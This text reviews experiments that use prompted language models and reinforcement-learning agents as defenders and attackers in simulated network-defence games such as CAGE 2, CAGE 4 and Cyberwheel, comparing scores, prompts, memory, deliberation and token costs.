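| Model | Instructions only | With examples | With examples and role |
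|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

Castro and colleagues used the third prompt from then on, including in the main comparison. It was the best of the three for GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini but the worst for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 922 points lower with it than with plain instructions. Averaged over the three models, the second prompt scored slightly better than the third, at −3,604 against −3,713. Some of these differences are surely noise.

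### What the agents did

Castro and colleagues also compared how often KEEP and o3-mini chose each action during one game against the standard attacker. KEEP mostly used Monitor, Sleep and Remove, which they describe as a passive strategy, and it restored hosts or blocked traffic only as a last resort. o3-mini mostly placed decoys and analysed hosts. It avoided Restore, and it used Remove or blocked traffic when other agents reported a possible compromise.

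KEEP may be less passive than its Sleep count suggests. Rice and colleagues note that KEEP cannot choose Sleep. The count probably came from the simulator's record, which lists Sleep whenever an agent is still busy with an earlier action, so a three-step Remove would add two Sleeps. In Rice and colleagues' games, the five agents of the released KEEP carried out about 77 Restores and 103 Removes per 500-step game, which would take up more than a quarter of their combined time. A team that restores machines this often is not saving Restore for emergencies, though the retrained version may behave differently.

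Unlike KEEP, the language model gave a reason for each action. To look for patterns, Castro and colleagues took 499 replies that o3-mini gave in one game as part of the mixed team. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then sorted the replies into four groups with a standard clustering method. They described each group by hand and also had GPT-4o summarise it.

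| Replies | Situation given in the reason | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | No suspicious activity | Place a decoy or analyse a host |
| 103 | Repeated low-level connection alerts, or a warning from another agent | Analyse, or Remove after a warning |
| 101 | A decoy is still in progress | Analyse, to check on the decoy |
| 93 | A decoy or an analysis has failed | Analyse, to find out why |

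Castro and colleagues see a structured defensive strategy here, and each reason sounds sensible on its own. But in the last two groups, which make up 39 per cent of the replies, the model was mainly reacting to the state of its own previous action. The 101 replies about unfinished decoys were mostly or entirely wasted, because the simulator silently drops any order to a busy agent, as Rice and colleagues found in its code. TTCP's rules require an agent to finish one action before it is prompted for another, but this scaffold prompted the model at every step.

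### Does a stated reason explain the action?

Castro and colleagues see explanations as one of the main advantages of language models, so it matters whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Their data cannot show whether they are, because a model can produce a plausible justification for an action it chose on other grounds. A model also writes its reply in order, so a reason written after the action cannot have influenced it. Before replying, o3-mini does some hidden reasoning that could shape the action, but the stated reason may or may not match it.

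Suppose the model's stated reason for choosing Remove is that agent 2 reported a compromise. To test this, an experimenter could delete agent 2's message, leave everything else the same, and rerun the model many times, since its answers vary. If it chose Remove just as often without the message, the stated reason would be wrong or at least incomplete. Castro and colleagues did not try this. Their clusters show which stated reasons tend to accompany which actions, and GPT-4o's summaries only condense the same text.

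By reading the models' stated reasons, Castro and colleagues noticed the confusion over who had sent a message and cases where the model had changed the meaning of an action. Someone supervising a real system would want to catch such errors, and KEEP offers no comparable text. But the stated reasons are evidence only that the language models write like a team of security operators, so the claim that they reason like one goes too far.

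These reasons also cannot explain the main result, in which a team of five GPT-4o-mini agents lost about 2,500 points. The reasons come from one game that o3-mini played alongside four KEEP agents. Castro and colleagues do not report action counts or clustered reasons for the GPT-4o-mini team.

### Four explanations for the gap

Castro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the language models' behaviour and low scores but did not rerun the games to test them. Evidence from elsewhere makes some of these reasons more plausible than others.

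**Missing actions.** The prompt left out Monitor, because it runs automatically, and Sleep, because Castro and colleagues wanted to keep the agent active. The model could therefore wait only by giving an invalid reply, which probably explains much of its heavy use of decoys and analysis when nothing was happening. It is a weaker explanation for the score, because neither action loses points and orders to a busy agent mostly do no harm. The exception is Restore, since the simulator deducts a point for every Restore order, even one it drops. When Rice and colleagues modified H-MARL Expert to keep issuing orders while its agents were busy, the agents carried out exactly the same actions as before.

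But an unnecessary decoy can cause an agent to miss an alert. CAGE 4 reports an event only in the step when it happens. H-MARL Expert's code therefore stores each alert until the agent deals with it, but Castro and colleagues' scaffold gave the model only the current observation. If an alert arrived while the agent was still placing a decoy, the simulator would drop the model's response, and the alert could be gone by the next step. Castro and colleagues do not list the lack of memory among their explanations, but it seems at least as important as the missing Sleep action.

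**Wording that discouraged Restore.** The prompt explained that Restore and traffic blocking could disrupt users, and Castro and colleagues suspect that this made the model avoid both. Without Restore, a defender cannot clean a machine on which the attacker has root access, and the attacker can go on disrupting services there for the rest of the game. KEEP's frequent Restores suggest that they are worth the disruption. This looks like the strongest of the four explanations, and changing a few sentences in the prompt would have tested it. The main doubt is that avoidance of Restore is documented only for o3-mini, so GPT-4o-mini may have behaved differently.

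CAGE 4 mostly penalises lost service, and Castro and colleagues object that real attackers often take control of a network without disrupting anything. They have a point. According to Rice and colleagues, Impact and DegradeServices are the only two attacker actions that change the reward directly, so an intruder who has root access and stays quiet doesn't lower the defenders' score. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) also warn that detailed reward functions can bias trained defenders towards worse and riskier solutions, and they evaluate defenders against the true state of the network rather than by reward.

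Castro and colleagues use this objection to explain the result against the Impact attacker. That attacker concentrates on a few machines, so a sleeping team may lose relatively few points even though the attacker has high privileges. The language models could then have protected the network better and still lost more points by getting in users' way. Showing this would require a count of the machines the attacker controlled in each case, which Castro and colleagues do not report. The objection is less convincing for the gap as a whole, because two of the five attackers specialise in the kinds of disruption that the score penalises, and KEEP did much better against them too.

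The language models' prompt left out the reward that KEEP had trained on. This must have lowered their scores, because the best response to an alert depends on penalties that nobody could guess, such as the one for failed work in Operational Zone A, which rises tenfold in Phase 2A. The prompt also described the harm Restore does to users but not the penalties for leaving an attacker in place. Measuring how many points the models lost would require a second run in which the prompt explains the reward. The telecoms company Orange has published code for a comparison of prompting strategies in the repaired version of CAGE 2, as *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware*.

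### Was it fair to hide the reward?

Castro and colleagues did not describe the reward to the model. They accept that doing so would raise the score, but think it would make the model's reasoning less realistic. Real incidents have no points table, and a model that knew the simulator's table might do better only by exploiting its point values, which would be useless on another network.

Real defenders, however, know a good deal about what their employer values. Someone on this military base would have told the security staff that network A's drones take priority during Phase 2A and that users there must be able to keep working. An experimenter could put that into the prompt in ordinary words, without numbers or any mention of a game, which would be more realistic than leaving it out. Castro and colleagues themselves say it is generally unfair to ask a general-purpose model to choose actions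 without the context that a trained agent has.

Hiding the reward is fair in a study of what a language model does by default when it receives alerts and a list of possible actions, but not in a comparison of how well different kinds of agent defend CAGE 4. The −2,547.2 figure comes from the first kind of study, so it is not a fair measure for that comparison.

### Other models and another network

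Castro and colleagues' result applies most directly to teams of GPT-4o-mini agents with no memory, no option to wait and a prompt that discouraged Restore. Such a team should not be defending a network. The models in the main experiments date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind today's best, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform with the same prompt. A stronger model would probably confuse fewer messages, but it would still have no access to alerts that the scaffold had not kept and no information about penalties that had not been mentioned to it.

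Outside CAGE 4, language models with no training for the task have beaten trained defenders. In Doppalapudi and colleagues' Cyberwheel experiments, a single language model acted as both planner and executor, and was compared with a hierarchical defender trained with PPO separately for each network size. On the network of 1,010 hosts, the attacker successfully moved to a new machine in 17.95 per cent of steps against the trained defender, and carried out its final Impact action in 15.2 per cent. Against Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, those figures were 1 per cent and zero. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, did almost as well. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters was hardly better than the trained defender, at 17 and 14.1 per cent, so the choice of model can decide which side wins.

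The task also suited a prompted model better than CAGE 4 did. The model chose from only three actions, one of which was to do nothing, and every reply it gave was valid. The observations included a fading record of past alerts and an estimate of how far the attack had progressed, so the model did not need its own memory of earlier events.

The trained hierarchy was also a weaker opponent than KEEP. Its performance fell steadily as the network grew, even though Doppalapudi and colleagues retrained it each time. They ran 20 episodes per condition with a single random seed, and the rates they published measure the attacker's progress but not the disruption to users. A defender could do very well on those rates by cutting off healthy machines along with infected ones, but in CAGE 4 it would lose points whenever someone tried to work on a machine it had cut off.

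## Varying the prompt, memory and structure of a language-model defender in CAGE 2

Castro and colleagues' language models differed from KEEP in their observations, memory, instructions and available actions, so it is hard to tell which difference lost them the most points. This is easier to test in CAGE 2, which has a single defender. Mohammadi, Davis and Kiely (2025) tried language models there in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026), in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, then kept the game fixed and changed one part of the agent at a time.

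The experiments covered six models: xAI's Grok, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Devstral, Alibaba's Qwen, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model ran in twelve versions of the agent, usually for 50 games per version, for a total of 3,475 games. Every game lasted 30 steps against B-line, a scripted attacker programmed with the shortest route to the operational server. These are mid-range or cheap models, and the strongest current ones may respond differently.

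The prompt contained a brief description of the defender's role and a glossary of five types of action: Monitor, Analyse, Remove, Restore and placing a decoy. It left out the network map, the attacker's route, the value of each host and the name of the game. The glossary included a warning that Restore has a "very high penalty", which is misleading because a Restore loses only one point, while an Impact on the operational server loses ten. All twelve versions included this warning, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have lowered every score. Castro and colleagues suspected that a similar warning lowered scores in CAGE 4.

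Invalid replies should matter less here than in CAGE 4, because a program checked each reply and, if it was invalid, sent the model the error message and gave it up to three chances to correct the reply. If every correction failed, the agent used Monitor. The scores therefore mostly reflect the models' decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is probably an exception. It did badly in every version, and Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that it could not reliably produce the structured replies the system needs.

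For comparison, the public CAGE 2 leaderboard lists 30-step scores against B-line of −3.47 for the best trained defender, −58.83 for a simple scripted one, −154.06 for random actions, and −218.65 for doing nothing. The table below gives the language models' average scores in six of the twelve versions. The "status list" is the output of a program that tracks the network, and "history" is a log of the agent's actions. "Deliberation" means extra steps in which the model questions and revises its reasoning.

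| Model | Raw observation | Raw observation and status list | Status list and history | Status list and history, full deliberation | Three agents | Three agents with deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −98.4 | −47.0 | −112.9 | −42.9 | −24.0 | −40.4 |
| Llama | −214.7 | −51.4 | −57.1 | −100.8 | −69.5 | −108.0 |
| Devstral | −155.1 | −72.6 | −79.3 | −40.9 | −37.8 | −127.4 |
| Qwen | −218.2 | −63.1 | −61.5 | −55.6 | −28.6 | −30.1 |
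| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −214.7 | −200.0 | −208.7 | −157.0 | −183.1 | −186.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −96.8 | −113.7 | −52.0 | −29.9 | −16.1 | −23.6 |
| Average tokens per game (thousands) | 22.5 | 24.7 | 32.5 | 149.4 | 97.2 | 227.5 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.

### A program that tracks the network

CybORG's raw observation is a long record of the processes, connections and services on each host. Given only this record, Llama, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored about as badly as a defender that does nothing, and well below one that chooses actions at random.

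The tracking program is ordinary code that doesn't call a language model. At the start of a game, it records the normal state of every host. At each step, it compares the processes and services on each host with that record and marks the host as changed if anything differs. It ignores short-lived connections because they cause false alarms. It also adds the defender's own decoys to the record so that they don't look like intruders.

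The program updates its labels after the defender acts. It labels a host normal after a Restore and "unknown" after a Remove. After an Analyse, it records the step when the action took place. The model receives a short list of the hosts not labelled normal, along with what the defender has already done to each. If every host is normal, the list is just one sentence.

Adding this list to the raw observation cut Llama's average loss by 76 per cent, Qwen's by 71, Devstral's by 53 and Grok's by 52. It did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Flash scored somewhat worse with it, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

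The list was especially good at preventing very low scores. A single missed intrusion can cause one, because B-line can repeat Impact once it reaches the operational server. Llama scored below −150 in 96 per cent of its games with the raw observation and in none with the list added. For Qwen, the share fell from 98 to 2 per cent. Adding the list raised Llama's token use only from about 9,000 to 12,000 per game, and it lowered Devstral's.

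Bogdanov and colleagues go a little too far in attributing the gain to better presentation rather than expert knowledge. The program never recommends an action or ranks hosts by importance, but someone had to decide that a new process matters and a brief connection does not. Comparing a machine with its normal state is also a basic method of detecting intrusions. The researchers acknowledge that these choices could influence the model's reasoning. The program therefore does part of a security analyst's job, and the model only has to decide how to respond.

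### Remembering the current game

The history lists the agent's past actions and the reasons it gave for them. The program shortens the history by merging each run of quiet steps into one line. Each step starts a fresh conversation with the model, so the agent's only record of earlier steps is what the program puts into the prompt.

When the agent had only the raw observation, adding the history improved all six models' scores. Qwen's average rose from −218.2 to −93.4. When the agent also had the status list, adding the history lowered the scores of four of the six models, and Llama's fell from −51.4 to −102.6. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the status list already contains most of the useful history, since it shows what the defender has done to each suspicious host.

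Removing the raw observation and keeping the status list and the history brought Llama back to −57.1, close to its best score. But the same combination was the worst of all twelve versions for Grok, which scored below −150 in 44 per cent of its games. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, improved from −136.4 with the status list alone to −52.0 with the history added. More information doesn't always help, and an experimenter who tested only one of these models could easily reach the wrong conclusion about memory.

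### Self-questioning and self-critique

Bogdanov and colleagues tested four levels of deliberation, each including the levels before it. At the lowest level, the model can ask itself a question before it commits to an action. At the next level it can also criticise its reasoning, and at the one after that it can write an improved version. The tools for these steps return the model's own words and prompt it to continue, so they add no information about the network.

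The highest level adds a "chain-of-thought" instruction, which tells the model to reason in steps: review the status list and the history, pick the most urgent host, gather details if necessary, get suggestions and choose one action. These steps resemble an incident-response checklist, so the highest level adds guidance as well as thinking time.

Qwen scored −61.5 without deliberation and between −92 and −94 at each of the three lower levels of deliberation. With the checklist it scored −55.6, but that gain over no deliberation is too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse at the three lower levels than without deliberation, and reached −29.9 with the checklist. Self-criticism alone seems to have been useless or harmful for these two models. Llama did worse at every level than without deliberation.

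Longer deliberation did help Grok and Devstral. Devstral's score rose from −79.3 to −40.9 at the highest level, although at the level just below it was no better than without deliberation. Grok improved at every level and finished at −42.9, a gain of 70 points. But it started from the prompt that combined the status list and history, which suited it worst. With the raw observation and the status list, Grok scored −47.0 without any deliberation and used about 21,000 tokens per game instead of 145,000, so a better prompt gave most of the same gain with far fewer tokens.

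### One agent or three

In the three-agent version, a planner can consult two assistants, which run on the same language model. The Analyst examines one host and returns a structured report on what has changed and how serious it looks. The ActionChooser receives the planner's description of the situation, ranks up to three actions and gives a confidence figure for each. Neither assistant sees the whole network or the full history, and only the planner can act.

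This version worked best for Grok, Devstral, Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash, and all four beat the simple scripted defender. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −16.1 and its worst game scored −20.5, a small gap for this simulator. Llama scored 12 points lower with three agents than with one, but that could be chance.

Bogdanov and colleagues attribute the three agents' gain to the division of labour, in which each assistant answers a narrow question in a fixed format. They may be right, but the three agents also had more information. The Analyst could look up a host's current and normal state, including its processes, whereas the single agent with the status list and history was told only that the host had changed. A fairer test would give the single agent the same two lookups. The single agent with the raw observation and the status list had most of those details but still scored lower than the three agents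 for every model except Llama. Access to the details probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though looking up one host when necessary is easier than searching a long record at every step.

It is also unclear whether this version included deliberation tools. The paper's main text states that none of the three agents had them, but an appendix implies that only the planner did. If the appendix is right, these scores show the combined effect of using three agents and giving one of them deliberation tools. The released configuration files should show which account is correct.

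Giving deliberation tools to all three agents lowered scores. Devstral declined most, with its average loss rising from 37.8 to 127.4 and the share of its games scoring below −150 rising from 2 to 44 per cent. Grok, Llama and Gemini 3 Flash also scored clearly lower. The paper reports a decline for all six models, but the differences for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are far too small to count as evidence. Every model used about twice as many tokens as before, or more.

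When an assistant criticises its own answer, it adds qualifications, and the planner can't distinguish those that reflect a real problem in the network from the assistant's habitual hedging. The caution builds up as it passes from one agent to the next, which Bogdanov and colleagues call a "deliberation cascade", and the defender waits too long.

In their example, from one of Devstral's games, a user machine already had several decoys, and the ActionChooser gave Monitor a confidence of 0.9, Analyse 0.8 and Restore 0.7. The planner chose Monitor. On the next step, the Analyst reported unknown processes and unusual outgoing traffic, and the planner restored the machine.

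A delay like this would be consistent with the explanation but wouldn't prove it. The defender loses only a tenth of a point for one more step of root access on a user machine, so the delay matters only if the attacker uses the time to get closer to the server. Nobody has yet counted how often such delays occur with and without the tools, or switched on deliberation for one assistant at a time, which Bogdanov and colleagues list as future work.

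### What the extra tokens buy

Since some versions use ten times as many tokens as others, Bogdanov and colleagues also calculated each version's gain per thousand tokens:

(average score − average score with the raw observation alone) ÷ thousands of tokens per game

For Llama with the raw observation and the status list, this measure is (214.7 − 51.4) ÷ 12.3, or about 13.3 points. With three agents it is 1.7. The status list with the raw observation also scores highest on this measure for Grok, Devstral and Qwen, which supports the paper's advice to write a good tracking program before adding more reasoning.

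The measure is less useful for deciding when to stop. For Qwen, going from that version to three agents raised token use from about 11,000 to 80,000 per game and cut the average loss from 63.1 to 28.6. The gain per token fell sharply, but someone protecting a valuable server would probably still pay for the extra tokens. Full deliberation in all three agents is harder to justify, whatever the budget, because it uses the most tokens and usually lowers the score.

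### Written lessons from earlier games

All the agents described so far started every game with no knowledge of previous ones. In a companion study, *FORGE*, the same research group (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents knowledge from earlier games without changing the models' weights. *FORGE* built on an earlier method called Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its failures and writes lessons for its next attempt.

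FORGE runs a population of agents in stages. After each agent plays, a separate reflection agent using the same language model turns the failed games into written memory, which is added to the prompt for later games. The memory consists of rules, worked examples of what to do in a situation, or a mixture of the two. A rule might be to restore a server as soon as an unknown process appears on it. At the end of a stage, FORGE copies the best-performing agent's memory to the rest of the population before the next stage begins. Once an agent performs consistently well, it "graduates" and its memory no longer changes.

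The game was again 30 steps against B-line. The twelve conditions paired each of four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) with three forms of memory. Written experience from FORGE improved the average score in all twelve, reducing the points lost by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7, or about 41 to 87 per cent, compared with agents that had no memory. In the best cases, about 1 per cent of games ended below −100.

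FORGE also beat Reflexion in every condition, by 29 to 72 per cent. Reflexion's agents learned alone, so a poor early lesson could stay in an agent's memory, whereas FORGE replaced the weaker memories with the best one. The gains remained when Bogdanov and colleagues removed the graduation rule, and they conclude that copying the best memory accounts for most of the improvement and that graduation mainly reduces computing time. The process resembles selective breeding as much as reflection, because the model writes many lessons, most of them perhaps mediocre, and the game's results determine which ones survive.

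Worked examples gave the best scores for three of the four models. Rules used about 40 per cent fewer tokens and were the best compromise between cost and reliability. Models with poor starting scores gained the most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a cheap model, but they also had more room to improve.

The main limitation is that FORGE's agents learned from and were tested against the same opponent, B-line, which follows a fixed plan. Some of the lessons may apply to network defense in general, but others may help only against an attacker that always heads straight for the same server. A trained policy has the same weakness, as King and colleagues showed when they slowed the attackers down. But a person can read written lessons and delete those that depend on B-line's plan.

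### Other prompts, attackers and networks

Orange's study, *From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware*, compares several language models, prompting strategies and forms of memory with a defender trained by PPO, using different attackers and network layouts in the repaired version of CAGE 2. In the title, "zero-shot" means that the model gets no examples or practice, and "reward-aware" suggests a prompt that includes information about how the game is scored.

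This design could separate two easily confused explanations for why a prompted model loses points. The model may lack information about what the game penalises, in which case a better description of the scoring would be enough to help it. Or it may have that information and still be unable to judge which response works, in which case it needs experience. The different layouts are also a serious test for the PPO defender.

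Orange's summary gives no scores, but the repository contains logs of every experiment and the code for the statistical analysis. Orange's results come from the repaired simulator, so they are not directly comparable with those of Bogdanov and colleagues.

### How far the models are from a trained defender

The trained defender that scored −3.47 is the winning contest entry, from Cardiff University. The comparison is fair in that this defender faced the same attacker over the same 30 steps in the original simulator, but one of its PPO specialists had trained against exactly this attacker. King and colleagues' own trained defenders scored slightly lower in the contest setting.

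These policies need a lot of training in the game. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), for example, describes CAGE 2 defenders trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 full games of 200 steps each. The language models in the twelve-version study had no training in CAGE 2, unless their training data included material about it, which Bogdanov and colleagues cannot rule out.

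The gap between −3.47 and each model's score with the raw observation roughly shows what the other changes achieved. The middle column below uses each model's best result from a better prompt alone (the status list, the history or both). The last column uses its best result from any of the twelve versions.

| Model | Gap with raw observation (points) | Share closed by a better prompt | Share left in the best version |
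|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94.9 | 54% | 22% |
| Llama | 211.2 | 77% | 23% |
| Devstral | 151.6 | 54% | 23% |
| Qwen | 214.7 | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 211.2 | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3 | 48% | 14% |

These shares are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of several noisy averages favours lucky ones. Even so, for five of the six models, having a program track the network removed between about half and three quarters of the deficit. Much of the apparent poor judgement was trouble reading a long, messy record. The trained defenders, which take in numbers rather than text, have less of this trouble.

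The remaining gap is small compared with the original one but large compared with the trained defender's losses. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six models, still lost more than four times as many points as the Cardiff entry, and Qwen lost more than eight times as many. Extra deliberation is unlikely to close this gap. It helped some models when a single agent deliberated, mostly when combined with a checklist, and it usually made results worse when all three agents did.

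Lack of experience is a more likely cause. FORGE's agents had several parts with separate roles from the start, and memories of past games still cut their losses by at least two fifths. That figure can't be added to the shares in the table, because the two studies started from different baselines and experience may partly make up for a poor view of the network. An agent that has learned which warnings matter has less need for a program to filter them. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to run the same agents with tracking, with memory, with both and with neither. Testing all four versions against an attacker absent from the practice games would also show how much of what the agents learned applies only to B-line.

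## Language-model and trained attackers against learned defenders

Most of the defenders described so far faced scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules. Two 2026 studies by a group led from Indiana University instead tested language models and trained agents as attackers against learned defenders. The results conflict. In the May study, an attacker trained with PPO alone compromised no machines in 200 games of CAGE 4. In the October study, a fully trained attacker disrupted the same network, against the same defender, in 78.5 per cent of its games, while the best language model did so in 18 per cent. On a much larger network in another simulator, the trained attackers failed completely and a language model won.

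The CAGE 4 defender in both studies was H-MARL Expert, which Singh, Rathbun and colleagues describe in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024). Under its hand-written rule, an agent investigates until it finds malicious files on a host, then switches to recovery. Exploits and escalations leave such files, so an attacker risks losing any machine it takes. The defender reacts to attacks but does not learn from them. An attacker can therefore train against the same defender it will be tested on, whereas a prompted model starts every game with no experience of that defender.

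### Prompted models, PPO alone and a hybrid

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) compared three attacker designs in CAGE 4, with 200 games for each attacker. In the first, a prompted language model chose every action. The paper gives the number of models as 14 but names 13, all open, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The second design was a PPO policy with no language model, and the third was a hybrid with a language model as planner and a PPO policy as executor.

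The hybrid's planner runs every 20 steps and whenever an action fails. It reads a summary of up to 600 tokens and returns an "intent", which includes a type of action, a target and a level of risk. The executor, the only part that learns, receives this intent at every step along with 445 numbers describing the state of the attack, and picks one of ten types of action. Ordinary code then turns that choice into a complete order, using the planner's target and a record of what the attacker knows.

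A game counted as a success if the attacker took over at least one host through its own exploit. The attack actions in the table are attempts to exploit a host, gain root access or cause impact, totaled over all 200 games.

| Attacker | Games with a compromise | Attack actions | Hosts found per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 60 (30%) | 266 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 26 (13%) | 290 | 10.2 |
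| Foundation-Sec-8B | 13 (6.5%) | 21,746 | 10.1 |
| DeepHat-7B | 8 (4%) | 9,741 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 (3.5%) | 2,490 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 (1%) | 1,103 | 10.1 |
| PPO alone | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-1.7B and PPO | 200 (100%) | 3,559 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and PPO, with Reflexion | 199 (99.5%) | 541 | 10.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B and PPO | 188 (94%) | 2,322 | 9.9 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B and PPO, with Reflexion | 182 (91%) | 3,765 | 10.0 |

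QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before it answers, rarely attacked, but it compromised a host in one game for every four or five exploit attempts. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco trained on security texts, made about 109 attempts per game and needed nearly 1,700 for each game in which it compromised a host. Exploits in CAGE 4 sometimes fail, but surely not that often, so the model probably aimed most of them at hosts where they could not work. The other seven named models never compromised a host.

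A filter protected the PPO policies from this mistake by removing every action that had no valid target at that moment. Shaikh and colleagues describe the filter only for PPO. If the prompted models played without it, part of their deficit comes from invalid actions, as in several of the earlier comparisons.

The two smallest Qwen3 models compromised a few hosts, but the versions with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters explored the network without ever attempting an exploit. Shaikh and colleagues do not explain why. The larger models may have kept scanning because it seemed prudent at every step, or they may have declined to attack, and their replies would probably show which. Size alone is a poor explanation, because QwQ-32B, from the same company, is as large as the biggest Qwen3 model and did best of all.

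### What the planner contributed

The success rate rose to between 91 and 100 per cent with a language model as planner. Adding Reflexion's written lessons made no clear difference.

However, this measure is easy to satisfy. The Qwen3 hybrid with Reflexion made 541 attack attempts in 200 games, or about 2.7 per game. A complete attack on a new host needs at least three attempts: an exploit, an escalation and an impact. So in some games the hybrid must have broken in without completing the attack. Shaikh and colleagues write that the hybrids reliably reached root access and impact, but they report no rates for either.

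They conclude that neither language models nor reinforcement learning can do the job alone. For reinforcement learning, that conclusion depends heavily on the reward they used. The executor earned whatever the defender lost, plus these bonuses and penalties:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Discover a host | +0.2 |
| Scan a host | +0.5 |
| Discover a subnet | +1 |
| Compromise a host | +5 |
| First compromise in a defended subnet | +8 |
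| Gain root access | +3 |
| Cause impact | +5 |
| Exploit without a scan, or escalate without user access | −0.05 |
| Attempt impact without root access | −0.1 |
| Follow the planner's intent | +1 |
| Depart from the planner's intent | −0.3 |

A game can last 500 steps, so an executor can collect hundreds of points just for following its planner, far more than it gets for a compromise. When the planner names an exploit, these points strongly encourage PPO to try one early in training. Without them, PPO alone settled on discovering hosts at nearly every step and never learned that an exploit earns 25 times as much. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the hybrid and did not tune it for PPO alone, so PPO alone could do better than 0 per cent.

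A language model doesn't need to be a good attacker to have this effect. Qwen3-1.7B took a host in 1 per cent of games on its own and in every game as a planner. Foundation-Sec did better alone but worse as a planner, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute to less reliable output. A short script that named the next attack stage for a known host might have worked as well as either model. The hybrid's success shows that PPO benefits from guidance in this game, but without a run that uses such a script or random intents, it doesn't show that the guidance has to come from a language model. Other hybrids, including those in which a language model helps set the reward, need the same kind of control.

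### The winner changes with the network

In October, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared the two pure designs, without the hybrid, in *No One Architecture Fits All*. Each attacker had a planner, which chose a tactic, a target zone and a level of risk, and an executor, which chose every action. Both parts were PPO policies in the trained attackers and prompted models with fixed weights in the language-model attackers, although language models can also be trained through play.

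The trained attacker came in three separately trained versions, which differed in when the planner set a new goal. The first set one every ten steps, the second did so sooner if the defender acted, and the third used a learned rule to decide when. Of the three language-model attackers, one used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, with the 120-billion-parameter model as planner and the 20-billion-parameter model as executor. Another used Foundation-Sec-8B in both roles, and the third used DeepHat-7B in both.

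Each of the six attackers played 200 games on each of three networks, for a total of 18 configurations and 3,600 games. The networks were CAGE 4 and two Cyberwheel networks, with 100 and 1,010 hosts. On Cyberwheel, the defenders were two-level policies trained on the network they defended and then frozen. An attacker won a game if it disrupted at least one host, using the Impact action or, in CAGE 4, DegradeServices. Rice and colleagues credit the paper for stating this criterion and for leaving reward out of the comparison. They put the standard error of a win rate over 200 games at less than four percentage points.

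The table shows the percentage of games in which each attacker gained root access and the percentage in which it disrupted a host.

| Attacker | CAGE 4: root | CAGE 4: disruption | 100 hosts: root | 100 hosts: disruption | 1,010 hosts: root | 1,010 hosts: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, new goal every 10 steps | 76.5 | 68.5 | 89.0 | 81.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Trained, new goal after defender events | 81.0 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
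| Trained, learned timing | 81.5 | 78.5 | 60.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss | 100.0 | 2.0 | 55.0 | 33.5 | 44.5 | 19.5 |
| Foundation-Sec | 96.0 | 18.0 | 85.0 | 50.5 | 91.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepHat | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues compare the best trained attacker with the best language model on each network. In CAGE 4, the trained attacker scored 78.5 per cent and the language model 18.0. The scores were 81.0 and 50.5 on 100 hosts, and 0.0 and 55.0 on 1,010 hosts. The gaps in CAGE 4 and on 1,010 hosts are so large that the choice of trained attacker doesn't change the winner. The result on 100 hosts is less certain, because the weakest trained attacker scored 51.0 per cent, about the same as Foundation-Sec.

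The reversal between the two Cyberwheel networks is almost entirely due to the trained attackers, which won most of their games on the smaller network and lost all 600 on the larger one. Foundation-Sec scored about the same on both, and gpt-oss did worse on the larger one.

DeepHat, another model built for security work, never disrupted anything. The choice of language model can therefore matter as much as the choice between prompting and training. The CAGE 4 language models also used many tokens, between 102,000 and 217,000 per game, and the two models with the highest token use won the least.

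The larger gpt-oss model won 95 per cent of its games in Lukáš and colleagues' version of NetSecGame, which had no defender, but only 2 per cent in CAGE 4, which had one. The goal, scaffold and rules also differed, so the defender may not explain the whole gap. Shaikh and colleagues ran no games with the defender switched off in either study, so their results do not show how much of any attacker's failure the defender caused.

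### Where each attack stopped

Every attacker completed discovery, scanning and at least one compromise in every game, according to the October paper. The differences appear after that.

On the 1,010-host network, the trained attackers discovered between 21 and 50 hosts per game on average, but almost never gained root access on any of them. Escalation works on a machine the attacker already controls, so they didn't have to reach another host first. Root access was also possible on this network, since Foundation-Sec gained it in 91 per cent of its games there. On the other two networks, between 83 and 95 per cent of the trained attackers' games with root access also had an impact.

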